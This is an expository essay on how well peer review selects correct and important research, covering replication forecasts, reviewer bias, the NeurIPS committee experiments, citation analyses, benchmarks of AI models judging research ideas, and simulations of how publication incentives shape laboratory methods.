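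Earlier prediction markets did better. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results for 103 findings and found that the markets correctly predicted 73% of the replication outcomes, with a correlation of 0.58. Averaging the participants' survey answers worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.56.

Reviewers could have found some of the forecasters' information in the original papers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and results are usually called significant when it is below 0.05. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that, in the pooled data, 74% of findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a significant p-value above 0.005. A reviewer who looked only at the p-value would have predicted the outcomes nearly as well as the markets.

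### Why doubtful papers pass review

If experts can partly predict which findings will fail, it seems odd that their colleagues approved those findings. One reason is that forecasters are better at ranking findings than at predicting how many will fail. In the 28 recent markets, even the least trusted finding had a price of 35%, and forecasters in the earlier markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. An equally optimistic reviewer might think one paper weaker than another and still expect both to be right. Forecasters may also have had an advantage because by 2019 they could have read about many failed replications that the original reviewers knew nothing about.

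A randomised experiment provides good evidence that reviewers also favour positive results. Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial report that differed only in whether the treatment worked. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, says that 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals assessed them and were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version. Both versions contained five planted errors, according to Science News's *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version with no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, although the methods sections were identical.

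In this experiment, reviewers checked the paper less carefully when its result was positive, or at least reported fewer faults. This is the opposite of what would protect readers from false positives, and it encourages the selective reporting described earlier. Registered Reports, which journals decide whether to accept before the results are known, are meant to remove this incentive.

People other than reviewers also favour positive results. Tyner and colleagues' programme examined every outcome in a sample of 200 published papers and found that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant. But authors may have left out non-significant results before any reviewer saw the papers. A study in the Peer Review Congress abstracts looked at 146 hypothesis-testing papers that two Spanish medical journals had either published or rejected. Of these, 143 had positive results, and the journals published two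 of the three negative papers. The bias in published research can therefore be much larger than the bias of reviewers.

Another possible explanation is that journals ask reviewers the wrong questions. In a survey in the same Peer Review Congress abstracts, 97% of editors of clinical journals said they considered criteria such as the validity of the data, but only 33% of the review forms included questions about important aspects of study design, 42% about statistics and 7% about measurement. Those forms are almost 30 years old, and NeurIPS, for example, now explicitly asks reviewers whether claims are well supported. But none of these questions is equivalent to asking for the probability that a finding will replicate.

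Asking reviewers more specific questions can help. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared the usual review of 119 clinical trial reports with assessments by junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. The junior researchers took an online course and used a tool that led them through the items a trial report should contain. On average, they judged 6.39 of nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual reviewers and 4.5 for random guessing. However, the study tested whether reviewers could tell if reports were complete, not whether they were true, and the course may have helped as much as the questions did. Merely reminding reviewers to use a checklist doesn't seem to be enough, since Cochrane found that reminder emails probably made little or no difference to how complete the published reports were.

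People asked directly whether a claim will replicate don't always judge well either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), participants used the repliCATS procedure to judge claims about the pandemic. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the study's main measure of accuracy. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

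Pooling more opinions has better support, at least for finding errors. Litvak's AI systems together found 93 errors, while the best one alone found 71. Each extra reader may notice what the others missed, as the calculation for three *BMJ* reviewers showed. A journal typically uses two or three reviewers per paper, while the markets had dozens of traders. Review panels are also small enough for the outcome to depend on who is on them, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees showed. But pooling also adds false alarms, and no experiment here compared how well small and large panels predicted replication for the same papers.

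Lack of time is a plausible explanation but poorly tested. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that *BMJ* reviewers in the training trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper if trained and 109 minutes if not. Two hours is not long enough to reanalyse a complicated study, but nobody in these experiments randomly gave some reviewers more time. Forecasters do not necessarily spend longer on each paper, so time may not explain the difference between them and reviewers.

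Reviewers often lack the data as well as the time. SCORE found available data for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed, according to the Center for Open Science. Other researchers could precisely reproduce the results of 77% of papers when both data and code were available, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Access to data would help reviewers catch mistakes in the analysis. However, most forecasters also judged findings without rerunning the analysis, so access to data cannot explain why they did better than chance.

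The preference for positive results has the strongest evidence of these explanations, because Emerson and colleagues changed only the result. It also fits the weak p-values of many findings that later failed to replicate. A reviewer who treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.001 as equally good because both are significant ignores one of the best available signs of whether a finding will replicate.

### The missing comparison with rejected papers

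SCORE shows how often approved findings fail to replicate. It cannot show how much review improves on chance, because nobody tried to replicate the papers that the same journals had rejected. To see how much this matters, suppose that journals accept a quarter of submissions and that, as in SCORE, 55% of the accepted findings replicate.

- If 55% of all submitted findings would replicate, reviewers might as well have chosen at random.
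- If only 28% of submitted findings would replicate, reviewers have almost doubled the rate. This is about what they would achieve if they ranked papers by how likely they were to replicate, with an AUC of 0.76 and normally distributed scores.

The replication rate of published papers is the same in both cases. SCORE is therefore strong evidence against treating approval as proof that a result is correct, but it doesn't show whether selecting for approval raises the share of correct results.

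Some studies compare approved papers with rejected ones, but they use weaker measures of correctness. In the study of the two Spanish journals, assessors used a questionnaire to score the quality of the methods in 100 published and 100 rejected papers, without knowing which were which. Quality was the only factor associated with publication, and at one journal the odds of publication were about 17 times higher for high-quality papers than for low-quality ones. This supports the claim that review selects for better methods. But published papers have usually been revised, so some of the difference may have arisen after the journals chose them. Good methods also make a correct result more likely but don't guarantee it.

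The COVID-19 preprints come closer to showing how well unreviewed work replicates, because they appeared online before any journal had approved them. About 66% of the 29 claims replicated, compared with 55% of SCORE's published claims. But with so few preprints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%. The preprints were also about a single, unusual subject, and the replication teams chose which claims to test based on their expertise and availability. The difference is therefore not evidence that review makes research worse. A fairer test would replicate randomly chosen accepted and rejected submissions to the same journals in the same years.

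## Can reviewers recognise important results?

Replication can show whether a result is correct, but no comparable experiment measures how much the result matters. Researchers have instead studied whether separate groups of reviewers agree about the same papers, and whether the work reviewers liked went on to influence other scientists.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS first sent papers to two committees in 2014, seven years before the experiment that found the four fatal flaws. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

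In the 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One accepted 206 and the other 195, but both accepted only 99 of the same papers, so they disagreed about 203 (23%). Most of their agreement was about what to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so about half of the conference's accepted list would probably change if it ran the review again.

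| | 2014 | 2021 | A lottery with 2021's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% | 77% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% | 23% |

The committees did clearly better than a lottery. The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often they agreed, because they include as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on about 27% of submissions.

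Some of the disagreement is harmless. The organisers showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews, and 48% of those who answered said the paper was borderline. Only 7% thought the other committee had been right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Careless reviewing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because authors disagree about their own work too. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

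### How disagreement limits a score

In 2021 the two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.59. As with single reviewers, this correlation is the share of the variance in scores that does not depend on who reviewed the paper. The correlation between one committee's average score and any property of the paper, including its significance, can therefore be at most the square root of that share, which is about 0.77.

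The true figure could be far lower, since committees can agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because if every committee made the same mistake, they would all reject the same kind of paper.

NeurIPS also asked its 2014 reviewers whether each paper could have a major impact on part of the community or was incremental. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, so the rating's correlation with actual impact could be at most about 0.52. Reviewers agreed less about impact than about overall quality, although offering only two possible answers can also lower the correlation.

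Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to individual opinion. They analysed about 6,000 scores from 2014, allowed for some reviewers being harsher than others, and found that half of the remaining variance was particular to the reviewer. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores that year. But averaging three reviewers should cancel out much of their individual opinion, so on these figures the correlation should have been about 0.75. Something else must have lowered it. Reviewers on the same committee may influence each other, so that they agree with their colleagues more than they would with an outsider.

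The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 they recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks, a distinction for the most impressive work, and agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other had chosen for short talks, known as spotlights. If both committees had simply picked the papers with the highest scores, a correlation of 0.59 would have produced about seven matching talks. With so few papers, the shortfall could be chance. However, the organisers also consider whether a talk would interest a broad audience, which may be harder to agree on than whether a paper is sound.

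### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the submissions. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, most of which had appeared elsewhere. They used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the results.

| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
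|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | Accepted | 0.25 |

The correlation of 0.05 is not statistically significant. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 review was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

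Part of the contrast is a selection effect, however, because accepted papers span only a narrow range of scores. If scores and log citations are normally distributed, and the conference accepted exactly the top-scoring quarter, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies a correlation of about 0.30 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is slightly less than two standard errors below 0.15, so chance could explain the rest of the contrast.

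The same calculation affects how the quality score compares with the other ratings. Reviewers' confidence seems to predict citations better than their quality scores do. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which people then find easier to cite. But the conference did not choose papers by confidence, so confidence ratings kept most of their range among the accepted papers. Across all submissions, the quality score may well have predicted citations just as accurately.

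Citations are also a poor measure of significance, because false results can attract a lot of them. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the general journals *Science* and *Nature*. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. This gap did not change after the failed replications were published, and only 12% of later citations of these papers mentioned the failure.

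If citations reward exciting but false results, the missing correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers. Reviewers who marked down an exciting paper with weak evidence would have been right to do so, even if it later became famous. But the correlation among rejected papers is then also weaker evidence in reviewers' favour. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, so reviewers and the scientists who cite papers may just like the same kind of claim. Rejected papers with good scores may also have been published in more prominent places than those with bad scores, and been cited more because more people saw them.

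People who test the research judgement of AI models have met the same difficulty. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the test's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of which projects are worth choosing.

### What medical journals turned down

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. On the whole, the journals' judgements predicted citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Lower reviewer scores also went with fewer citations, and unlike at NeurIPS, this was true of accepted papers as well as rejected ones.

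But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers. This suggests that they were not much good at spotting outstanding work, particularly because appearing in a leading journal tends to bring a paper extra citations. It does not show that they were biased against such work, because they accepted only 62 of the manuscripts. Even if acceptance had nothing to do with later citations, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the top 14 was among those 62.

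Editors made most of these mistakes, desk-rejecting 12 of the 14 papers before reviewers saw them. *Nature* reportedly rejected Karikó and Weissman's paper in a similar way. An editor who handles hundreds of manuscripts has to judge the significance of each in minutes.

### Reviewers and novel proposals

Reviewers can miss important work if they distrust anything unfamiliar. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this distrust in a real competition for research grants at a leading medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who each scored 15, giving 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of the standard medical index terms describing it had never appeared together in the published literature.

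Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own speciality. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so harsh experts choosing to review certain topics cannot explain the second pattern. Boudreau and colleagues also argue that the results don't fit evaluators marking down rivals out of self-interest. They think it more likely that experts notice more faults in work they know well, and that people find it hard to judge combinations of ideas they have not seen before.

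Evaluators who give novel proposals low scores may be judging their chances fairly, since most unusual ideas fail. But a funder might reasonably support a proposal that will probably fail if it has a small chance of leading to a major discovery. Average scores can make such proposals hard to identify, because a risky proposal and a mediocre one can receive the same score.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

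Reviewers of a finished paper can at least look at the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much reviewers' opinions of an idea change once somebody has carried it out. They started from an earlier study in which experts scored research ideas about language models, some written by human researchers and others by an AI system. The experts preferred the AI's ideas.

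They then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one of these ideas at random, 19 by humans and 24 by the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. They could change details such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method. 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers and the code.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
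|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. It is less certain that they ended up worse. The final difference is statistically significant if every review counts separately, but the four or five reviews of each project are not independent evidence about its idea. If each project counts once, the difference could be due to chance.

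Poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. Reviewers thought both groups followed the original ideas equally faithfully and wrote equally good code, although the researchers with AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113). This is not the optimizer's curse either, because nobody had picked these ideas for their high scores. Something about the AI's ideas made them look better as proposals than they turned out to be.

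For most measures, the first score was only weakly correlated with the final one. Among the AI's ideas, those first rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting in the end. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, but better informed ones, because the reviewers could see whether the method had worked. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study doesn't show how good today's models are at having ideas. Its evidence about human reviewers is less likely to be out of date.

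### Choosing between safety research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether AI models can judge research proposals as well as people can. Their results also show how little people agree with each other. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for research on AI safety (preventing harm from AI systems). Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them judged each proposal.

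At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared these revised judgements with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Overall agreement was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, the others agreed 68% of the time.

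Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, which an experiment could settle. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which is the kind of disagreement Kuhn described.

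For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with 77% of these choices. Experts can agree on clear cases, but the figure leaves out most of the comparisons a funder would have to make.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Some of the errors occurred because the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though they were instructed not to. Without the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had answered the same question.

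In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers, while the models had not. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is not long enough for a considered opinion.

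TASTE is also limited because nobody has carried out the proposals. It measures whether models share researchers' preferences, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. Given what happened to the ideas in the study by Si and colleagues, there is little reason to treat researchers' first impressions as correct, even when they are confident.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar problem. It compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were AI-written rated the AI proposals as nearly as well presented, but much less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but the experts would have given the same ratings if they marked down unfamiliar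 ideas, as the evaluators in the grant competition did.

Designing a good study may be easier than choosing a good question, at least for AI. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

### What selecting hard on scores would favour

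Reviewers are best at recognising work that will matter little. Among the papers that NeurIPS rejected, those with lower scores were cited less, and manuscripts that the medical journals dismissed early had less influence later. Reviewers can also tell whether a paper addresses something their field already cares about, which is part of its significance. They are much less reliable at identifying the few results that will matter most and at judging how an untested idea will turn out.

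Review is more useful for discarding the bottom half of a pile of papers than for finding the best one. If the correlation of 0.30 between scores and citations held at every level, the top-scoring paper out of 1,000 would be about one standard deviation above average in citations, ahead of roughly 83% of the others. A perfect judge would find a paper more than three standard deviations above average. Comparing 10,000 papers instead would raise the top-scoring paper's citations only from about 0.97 to 1.16 standard deviations above average.

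Strict selection also magnifies the effect of reviewers' prejudices. Suppose unconventional papers are as good as the rest but score half a standard deviation lower on average. If a conference accepts about a quarter of papers, an unconventional one has about half the usual chance of getting in. If it accepts one in 100, the chance falls to less than a quarter of the usual one, and at one in 1,000, to about a sixth. An automated research system that wrote thousands of papers and kept only the highest-scoring few would therefore discard most of the unconventional papers that unbiased reviewers would have kept, even if its own reviewers were only mildly biased against them.

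## How publication rewards shape research methods

Selection for approval can act on laboratories as well as on papers. When a laboratory publishes a lot, it attracts grants, its students get jobs and take its methods with them, and other scientists copy it. Careless methods can therefore spread if they produce more publishable papers, even when every scientist is honest and, unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, ignores the reward.

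In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) compare the spread of research methods with the evolution of the giraffe's neck. Giraffes that happened to have longer necks got more food and left more offspring, so necks grew longer over generations, and not because giraffes stretched them. Research methods can evolve in the same way because they vary, they affect who gets a job, and students learn them from their supervisors.

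### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 competing laboratories. Each has three characteristics that can change over time:

- Power: the chance that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. This covers the whole investigation, including how the laboratory interprets its data.
- Effort: how rigorously it works, from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower research.
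- Replication rate: the share of its investigations that repeat a published finding.

At each step of the simulation, a laboratory with effort e starts an investigation with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). A new hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. A laboratory with power W gets a positive result with probability W when the hypothesis is true and W/(1 + (1 − W)e) when it is false. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones, so reviewers in this model cannot tell true positives from false ones. Each new finding earns the laboratory one point.

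The program then picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It picks ten again and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change.

In one set of simulations, Smaldino and McElreath left out replication, fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change from a starting value of 75. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose. The table shows why, using their formulas to calculate the expected results for one laboratory over 1,000 steps.

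| Effort | False positive rate | Papers | Correct papers | False papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 78 | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 20% | 199 | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 67% | 680 | 80 | 600 |

In this model, the most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, so other laboratories are much more likely to copy it. It also publishes a greater number of correct papers, because carelessness in the model speeds up research without making true effects harder to detect. But 88% of its papers are false, and readers don't know which ones.

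When Smaldino and McElreath let statistical power change in their model but held effort fixed, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested. The researchers consider this unrealistic because institutions can measure some aspects of power and would not tolerate such methods.

Scientists who check a result before submitting it can lose a paper that a less careful laboratory could have submitted. In *Scientific Utopia*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe a study of 1,979 people in which political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than people on the far left or right (p = 0.01). Before submitting it, Nosek and Motyl repeated the study with 1,300 people, which gave them a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first. The effect disappeared (p = 0.59), and they did not publish the finding, although Motyl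 was about to look for a job. They admit that one reason they did not ignore the replication was that their colleagues knew about it.

### Why replication did not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model on generous terms. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned the laboratory that ran it half a point. A laboratory gained 0.1 points if a replication confirmed its finding and lost 100 if a replication failed. Even when half of all investigations were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

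This happened because a few careless laboratories were lucky. In a simpler simulation without evolution, frequent replication could give careful laboratories a higher average score than careless ones, but the highest scores still belonged to careless laboratories that had avoided a failed replication. Suppose that five of the ten laboratories the program picks are careless, and each has a 20% chance of avoiding a failed replication. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and that laboratory will probably have the most points. Choosing the top scorer therefore rewards luck, as it did when an editor picked the best of 100 papers.

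In another simulation, the replication rate could evolve along with effort. The original paper reported that the rate rose slowly to about 8%, but a coding error caused this result. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version of the model, which Kohrt's team wrote from the published description without looking at the original code. In the corrected simulation, the rate rose to nearly 100% before falling again.

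The points explain this rise and fall. At first, a new hypothesis had a 12.5% chance of producing a publishable result, so replication earned four times as many points on average (0.5 against 0.125). But replications were publishable even if they were careless, so effort kept falling. Eventually, careless tests of new hypotheses produced so many false positives that they earned more points than replication. The false positive rate ended at 67%, as shown in the last row of the table.

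Smaldino and McElreath published a correction in 2023, and their main conclusion still holds. Their paper had been in print for more than six years before the replication appeared, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that code review alone would have revealed the mistake. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* also reproduced the original decline before testing audits as a remedy.

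### Evidence from real laboratories

In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies had too little statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Smaldino and McElreath checked whether methods had improved in practice since then. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect, meaning a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, was only 24%. It showed no sign of increasing over time, and the year explained only about 0.1% of the variation.

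These figures show that decades of advice had no visible effect. They are weaker evidence for the model, which predicts that methods get worse, because statistical power was low throughout. Scientists may have ignored the advice, or selection may have cancelled out its effect. The figures also end in 2011, so they cannot show whether later publicity about failed replications made a difference.

The assumption that publications win jobs has more direct support. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, France's national research organisation, which found that new recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* reports that a scientist's number of first-author papers is the biggest predictor of academic success. However, *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*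 cautions that it remains unclear how much such incentives change what researchers do.

Real science also seems to be in better shape than the model's final state. SCORE replicated about half of the findings it tested, which would be very unlikely if 88% of published findings were false. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that plenty of good science survives, partly because careers also depend on the quality of the work and the respect of colleagues.

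Rewarding scientists for publishing in prestigious journals rather than for publishing many papers would not necessarily help. Smaldino and McElreath expect this to favour surprising results, which are more likely to be false. They cite one study finding that papers in high-impact journals have no more statistical power than papers elsewhere, and another finding that these journals retract papers more often, though partly because readers examine their papers more closely.

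### Why small studies pay

Scientists might also choose weak methods deliberately, because several small studies can produce more publishable results than one large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 390 people in each of two groups. With about 80 in each, the chance is 24%, which is the average chance Smaldino and McElreath found. The participants needed for 100 large studies would be enough for about 500 small ones.

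If 10% of the hypotheses were true and the false positive rate were 5%, the large studies would produce an average of 12.5 significant results and the small ones 34.5. But 65% of the small studies' significant results would be false, compared with 36% for the large ones. The small studies are therefore more attractive to a scientist who needs publications than to a reader who wants to know which hypotheses are true.

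In *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, Higginson and Munafò (2016) calculated the best strategy for a scientist who wants to advance their career. The scientist divides a fixed budget between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and large confirmatory studies, which test earlier findings. Journals publish exploratory studies only if the results are significant, and prefer larger samples. Each extra paper adds less to the scientist's career than the last, but new findings earn a bonus.

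"Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions" (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models a scientist who divides a fixed research budget between exploratory and confirmatory studies to maximise career success. With realistic parameter values, the scientist would do best by spending most of the budget on small exploratory studies with 10% to 40% statistical power. About half of the published conclusions would then be wrong. If false positives did not help the scientist's career, the best sample size would be four times larger.

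Reviewers could change this strategy by demanding larger samples. In the model, the share of correct papers approaches 100% as journals become stricter, although very strict requirements eventually end exploratory research. Higginson and Munafò point out that some fields have raised their standards. Genomics now uses large samples and very strict significance thresholds, and particle physicists announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong no more than about once in 3.5 million cases.

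The most profitable sample size also depends on the hypotheses being tested. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (Braganza, 2020) models a scientist who weighs the income from positive results against the cost of participants. Small samples are more profitable if true effects are rare or small, or if papers bring in little money. In one example, where each paper pays for 200 pairs of participants and true effects are of medium size, the smallest possible study is the most profitable unless more than about a third of hypotheses are true. A scientist whose hypotheses are more likely to be true therefore has more financial reason to test them with larger samples.

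### When careful laboratories win

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reversed Smaldino and McElreath's result by letting effort improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses. In the earlier model, laboratories pick hypotheses at random, and effort affects only how well they test them. But a laboratory that reads widely or works out a theory in detail may be able to rule out unlikely ideas before running experiments.

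In Stewart and Plotkin's model, the chance that a hypothesis is true depends on a laboratory's effort, e, and equals (b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e. It is b₀ at the minimum effort of 1 and approaches a higher value, b₁, as effort increases. Their main example uses 1% for b₀ and 25% for b₁. In the model, journals publish only positive results, and nobody rewards a laboratory for being right.

The table shows how many papers a laboratory would publish per 1,000 opportunities. The calculation uses Stewart and Plotkin's formulas without replication, and assumes that laboratories detect every true effect and cannot reduce their false positive rate below 4%.

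| Effort | If 25% of hypotheses are true regardless of effort | If effort raises the share from 1% towards 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 290 | 186 |
| 7 | 237 | 210 |
| 20 | 208 | 200 |

When every laboratory has good hypotheses without trying, less effort always means more papers. When good hypotheses take effort, a laboratory with an effort of 7 publishes more than one with an effort of 2, because its hypotheses are more often true and true hypotheses produce more positive results. Likewise, in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, effort collapsed when laboratories always had weak hypotheses or always had strong ones, and remained high only when they had to work for strong ones. The simulations also used new formulas for error rates, but these did not reverse the result, because effort still collapsed under them until it could improve the choice of hypotheses.

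In the first row of the table, a laboratory that makes the minimum effort confirms every hypothesis and publishes nearly five times as much as one with an effort of 7. Careful science can therefore withstand small declines in effort but not a sudden switch to confirming everything. Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that the bad outcome is also stable as long as new findings are rewarded at least as much as replications.

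Careful science also depends on how good a field's methods and theories are. In the main example, it survives without replication only if careful laboratories can keep their false positive rate at or below 8%. If effort can raise the share of hypotheses that are true to 50%, the methods can be somewhat worse. Replicating even 1% of studies makes the requirement easier to meet, although replication alone does not produce good science.

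It is uncertain whether careful laboratories choose better hypotheses. Forecasters partly predicted which published findings would replicate, which suggests that people can to some extent tell good hypotheses from bad ones, but the forecasters had already seen the original results. Judging untested ideas seems harder, since experts' first ratings of AI research ideas only weakly predicted how well the ideas later turned out. Stewart and Plotkin's assumption is most plausible in fields with strong theories, where a scientist can rule out many ideas by calculation. In fields without strong theories, Smaldino and McElreath's model may be closer to the truth.

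### Giving way to referees

These models treat reviewers as a filter, but reviewers also ask authors to change their papers. In *Publishing as Prostitution?*, the economist Frey (2003) argues that authors get published only by "slavishly following the demands made by anonymous referees". He calls this intellectual prostitution, which he defines as acting against one's convictions to get a reward, and adds that most people who refuse cannot enter academia or have to leave it. If so, a tendency to give in to referees could spread in the same way as careless methods. Frey would have editors decide whether to publish a paper, while referees only suggest improvements that authors can ignore.

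In *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline*, Bedeian (2004) reports a survey of 173 lead authors who had published in one of two leading management journals between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 67 (38.7%) believed that an editor or referee had recommended revisions out of personal preference. This figure does not measure how many made changes they thought were wrong, because authors can refuse a request or accept one they consider a harmless matter of taste. The survey also covered only published authors, so it left out anyone rejected for refusing to make changes.

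A referee who makes an author withdraw a false claim may also be forcing the author to act against a conviction. Frey's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that published results are correct only if referees are often wrong when they disagree with authors. The survey did not test who was right.

Referees' demands may do more harm to a paper's significance. Bedeian describes Greg Myers's study of two biology manuscripts that went through several rounds of revision. The authors had to claim that their work was new, but referees could dismiss it as irrelevant if it moved too far from established ideas. Myers warned that the published claims were not necessarily more correct than the original ones, and he concluded that such negotiations make the scientific literature more uniform. That conclusion fits the grant competition in which evaluators marked down highly novel proposals, although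 two manuscripts are too few to show how often this happens.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Reviewers can change their behaviour too. You, Cao and Gurevych's model fixed the amount of checking, but in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, published in November 2026, Hongze Liu and colleagues let reviewers choose how carefully to work. In their model, authors do either acceptance-oriented research, designed to score well, or exploratory research, which may lead to a discovery but is less certain to win approval. Reviewers either assess a paper carefully or rely on signs of quality that take little effort to check, such as its presentation.

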